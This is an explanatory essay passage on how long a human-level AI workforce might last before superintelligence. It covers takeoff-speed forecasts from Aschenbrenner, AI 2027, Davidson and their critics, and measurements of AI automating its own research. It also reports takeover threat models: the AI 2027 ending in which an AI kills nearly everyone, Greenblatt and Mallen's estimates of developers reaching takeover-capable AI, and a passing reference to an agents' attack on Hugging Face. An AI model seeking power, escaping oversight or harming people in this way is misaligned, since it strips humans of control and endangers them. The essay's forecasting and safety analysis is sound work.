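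A tenfold speed-up is modest for about a million times more research effort. In the formula MacAskill and Moorhouse use, with an exponent of 0.75, the same increase would speed up research more than 30,000-fold. Aschenbrenner's figure is much lower because he expected a shortage of chips for experiments. He argued, as Davidson later did, that AI researchers could choose and check their experiments more carefully, and he thought they would get ten times as much out of the same chips. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and badly chosen experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

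He thought the last 10% of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, which could delay all this by a couple of years. His best guess was a tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

The objection he found most compelling came from James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. One answer is that academics have few chips, which suggests that extra researchers add little without more chips. But academics also can't see the laboratories' unpublished results, whereas AI researchers inside a laboratory could read the results of every experiment it had run.

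### The story told in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a similar story month by month, following OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Speed of its algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
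| Early 2026 | Coding agents that help its researchers | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | A model almost as good as its best engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | A model that programs better than any person | 4 times |
| September 2027 | A model that does AI research better than any person | 50 times |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | Faster still |

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its new AI programmer in March 2027. Together they match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This speeds up AI progress only fourfold, because research also needs chips and good ideas about what to try. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than humans, and the human-level stage is over. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and its AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company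 slows down and keeps control of its AI, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

Customers use little of this AI workforce. In Dean's forecast for the scenario, the leading company uses about a fifth of its compute to serve them by the end of 2027, and about 35% to run research experiments.

The authors never all agreed on the dates as a prediction. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He also said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, since each added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

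### How AI 2027 has compared with events

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares each of the scenario's predictions with what happened, and estimates that the real world is moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at roughly $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. Scores on a well-known programming test were behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

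At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 become 32, so events set at the start of 2027 would happen in late 2027. Events set at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and after allowing for this they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

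The August update also included a simple forecast of when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

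This result depends on a starting value that nobody has measured well. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to 2029.

The biggest change came in November, after METR studied progress at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided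 nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean that a company would choose AI researchers working without people over the world's best human team working without AI.

This forecast moved so far because of one estimate that it could easily move back. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the same arithmetic applied to that range gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

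### Why the human-level stage might be brief

The case that a stage of large AI workforces without superintelligence would be brief depends on AI companies using their AI workers for AI research first. A company that wants to automate accounting has to persuade thousands of customers to reorganise, but it can put AI workers to work on AI research on its own computers the same day. This research needs no robots or permits, and better AI makes every later AI worker more valuable.

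AI companies are already automating some of their own research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

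These figures come from the companies themselves and, like the share of code that AI writes, don't measure how much research has sped up. But such a steep rise in five months makes it less likely that AI research will be among the last kinds of work companies automate.

Scarce chips might not prolong the stage by much either. Under the estimate Epoch AI pointed to of how well researchers can substitute for chips, a million times more researchers would make progress about 5.6 times faster. The decade of progress that Aschenbrenner thought could fit into one year would then take a little under two, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A shortage of chips could hold AI near human level for many years only if the lowest estimates are right. Under those estimates, adding researchers can't double the speed of progress.

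### Why it might last

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and that the focus on research is a mistake. Deliberate research explains only part of economic growth. The rest comes from investment, people learning on the job, and businesses copying better methods from one another.

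They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. A good researcher has to pursue goals for months, notice when something is going wrong, and work with equipment and other people. AI that could do all of this could already do most other jobs done on a computer, so companies would be using it widely before it could replace researchers. The human-level workforce would then have years to change the economy.

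The reply is that AI research could be an exception, because it happens almost entirely on computers and developers can train models specifically for it. It also only needs to be the most valuable use of AI for the companies that own the chips, not for the whole economy. Erdil and Barnett's side can answer that those companies need customers to pay for the chips. A laboratory that kept four fifths of its compute for itself, as in Dean's forecast, would have to charge very high prices for the rest or find investors willing to wait a long time for returns.

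The two sides also interpret the same test results differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Mechanize, the company Erdil and Barnett helped found. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can agree with Lifland about how fast scores will rise and still expect a long wait for AI that can do most jobs, so more high scores will do little to settle the argument.

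The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself until it is far beyond human level. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this prediction needs very strong evidence because it requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time. He expects the acceleration to stop because good ideas get harder to find, some step in the process usually holds up the rest, and chips and energy run short. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

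The AI Futures Project's model has a similar pattern built in, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding a fixed number of points to a general index of AI ability. This makes a 100,000-fold gain in algorithms less dramatic than it sounds, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, since enough points would still be a large improvement.

Defenders of a brief stage can accept much of Thorstad's argument. Their scenario needs only one large burst of progress, which might happen even if growth later died away. Aschenbrenner conceded that the acceleration couldn't last forever, but thought that going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would overcome diminishing returns long enough for such a burst. Thorstad's objections are weaker against a burst that ends somewhat above human level than against unlimited growth.

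Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, describes more practical obstacles in *Brakes on an intelligence explosion* (2025). He argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from painstaking work on training data. Models also improve one skill at a time, so a model that becomes excellent at programming won't necessarily become good at deciding what to research. AI workers could do some of the data work, but they would still have to train a model to find out whether the new data helped.

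*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, supports a position between the two sides. It argues that growth that approaches infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this. Much depends on the generation time, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes.

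Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, and successive generations multiply research output by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, output has grown 1,024-fold, and the growth is still accelerating. But because each generation takes three months, output stays finite at every date and people have three months to react between generations. If each generation took a year, the same growth would take four years.

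### Davidson's estimate of the time between partial and full automation

In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long this transition would take. He measures from when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. The length of this period depends roughly on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them, and on how fast effective compute grows.

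Davidson's best guess for the distance was about 10,000-fold. In a discussion of related work, Greenblatt put recent growth at around 4-fold a year from hardware and 3- to 4-fold from algorithms, or about 14-fold together. At that rate, covering the distance takes 3.5 years. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times faster throughout, it would take about eight months. If hardware growth fell to 2-fold a year and algorithms didn't speed up, it would take almost five years.

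In the full model, investment rises as AI becomes more useful, and AI gradually speeds up research on both chips and software. Davidson gave even odds that the transition would take less than three years, with about a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years. He expected superintelligence within about a year of full automation.

This partly supports both sides. AI would probably spend a few years able to do a large and growing share of human work, long enough for the economy to change a great deal. But the stage in which AI could do everything people can, and no more, would be short. A human-level workforce would last only if progress stalled, or somebody stopped it, near the end of Davidson's transition.

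The least certain input is how much more effective compute the last tasks need than the first 20%. Nobody knows whether it is ten times or a billion times more. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take less than a year and a billionfold increase nearly eight years.

### The scenarios side by side

| | Human-level AI workforce | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | Very large numbers of AI workers, and the machines they run | Systems that think far better than any person |
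| Pace | Years to decades | Months from human level to far beyond it |
| Main bottleneck | Chips, power, factories, and tasks that only people can do | Chips for experiments, and the time needed to train new models |
| Visibility to the public | High, because AI workers appear throughout the economy | Possibly low until late, because the work happens inside a few companies |
| Spread of power | Many developers, suppliers and governments have some influence | The leading developer and its government could gain a decisive lead |
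| What must go right for safety | People must supervise millions of AI workers, fix flaws they share, and keep power and income widely spread | Developers must make the systems safe before people become unable to check their work |

A human-level workforce changes the world mainly by doing more work, and most work eventually needs factories, power stations or customers, which limits the pace. Software research needs these much less, so a company could reach superintelligence while the rest of the economy looked almost normal, although slow factories and drug trials would then limit the new system too.

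Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, who work on AI safety, explain that how much say others have over a developer depends partly on whether it could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI had increased the production of computing power more than tenfold above its existing trend. If the developer needed that increase first, it would have to sell AI labour to companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. New chip factories would take years to build, and everyone could see what AI was doing to the economy. ASML, the Dutch government and anyone else the developer depended on could also set conditions.

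In a software-only run, the developer improves its AI on chips it already has or can easily buy, so it needs nobody's cooperation. If AI better than the best human experts arrives before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen estimate a 75% chance that developers could reach takeover-capable AI without a massive expansion in chips, and about a 60% chance that they would. They say they could easily revise these estimates.

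One commenter thought the estimates were too high, arguing that AI has improved because companies added chips, raised spending and improved algorithms together, and that nothing in this history suggests algorithms will suddenly outpace the other two. Greenblatt replied that the same history could support the opposite conclusion. Algorithms improved 3- to 4-fold a year while research labour, adjusted for duplicated effort, grew only about 1.6-fold. The return on that labour would be excellent if the researchers caused the improvement, but poor if the extra chips caused most of it. He put the chance that software alone could produce runaway growth at roughly 50%.

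The need for chip makers spreads power only somewhat, because the companies that matter are in a handful of countries. Most of the world's governments would have no more influence than before. But it does add several parties that could insist on safety rules, and it makes a secret attempt much harder.

A developer's lead over its rivals also matters more if AI research speeds up sharply. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors judged the real gap between the leading American companies to be at most two months in early 2026. They also saw no sign by August that China had merged its AI companies into one national project, as it does in the story in mid-2026. A two-month lead gives a developer little power if progress stays gradual, but if AI research becomes 50 times faster, two months would bring as much progress as eight years do now. The September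 paper that GovAI summarises therefore warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

Safety work would also be very different. Developers of a human-level workforce can learn from failures like the attack on Hugging Face, because people can still read the agents' messages and understand their plans. Such a workforce would still be dangerous, since it might be able to defeat people by numbers alone. But if superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI, developers lose much of the opportunity to learn. They would have to solve the remaining problems in months, probably by asking AI systems to check their own successors.

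### What forecasters expected in late 2026

More than 20 people wrote the September paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder; and Anton Korinek, whose growth scenarios stop well short of an explosion. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Once AI reaches expert level, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top researchers.

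The workforce is the same as in the human-level scenario, but the authors expect it to work on AI. They say preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that they call an intelligence explosion far from certain, and that a shortage of compute or slow training runs could prevent many of the scenarios they describe.

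Other forecasts became more urgent during the autumn. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off gradually, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

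In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also points out that many of the new forecasts are responses to METR's report, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. This suggests that part of the sudden shift is forecasters catching up with older evidence.

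These forecasts mostly favour a brief human-level stage, but the AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Governments and companies could choose to go slower. The September paper recommends preparing a speed limit on growth in AI capabilities, ways to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow down if necessary. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models by then.

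A deliberate limit on AI capabilities could keep the AI workforce at human level for a long time, even if technical progress would otherwise make that stage brief. Companies would stop building more capable systems and run more copies of the ones they had. The limit would have to cover better algorithms as well as larger training runs, since otherwise progress could continue on existing chips. It would also have to bind rival companies and countries, each of which could gain by breaking it.

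### Observations that would favour each view

The most informative measurement would be how much AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. If AI's share of Anthropic's work rose from 26% to 80% and progress went from twice its historical rate to ten times, the stage before superintelligence would probably be brief. If progress instead stayed at about twice its historical rate, people, chips or training time would be limiting it.

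The order in which AI replaces jobs would test Erdil and Barnett's claim. They would expect AI to replace many office workers before it could replace AI researchers. If AI laboratories ran almost without human researchers while most accountants still had their jobs, that would favour Aschenbrenner's view.

Epoch AI thinks growth in the supply of chips could slow around 2029, which would help show how much progress in algorithms depends on extra chips. If algorithms kept improving quickly anyway, a software-only run would become much more plausible. If their progress slowed too, the human-level stage could last for many years.

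How companies divide their chips would be an earlier sign. Dean forecasts that they will move compute from customers to their own experiments. A company preparing for a long human-level stage would have more reason to sell as much AI labour as it could. A growing delay between a model's internal use and its public release would also suggest that developers valued their own research above sales.

Public knowledge about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some early laws require AI developers to publish safety information, but they don't focus on how much of the research AI is doing. The September paper recommends that governments require companies to report this, along with the pace of progress and how they divide their research spending.
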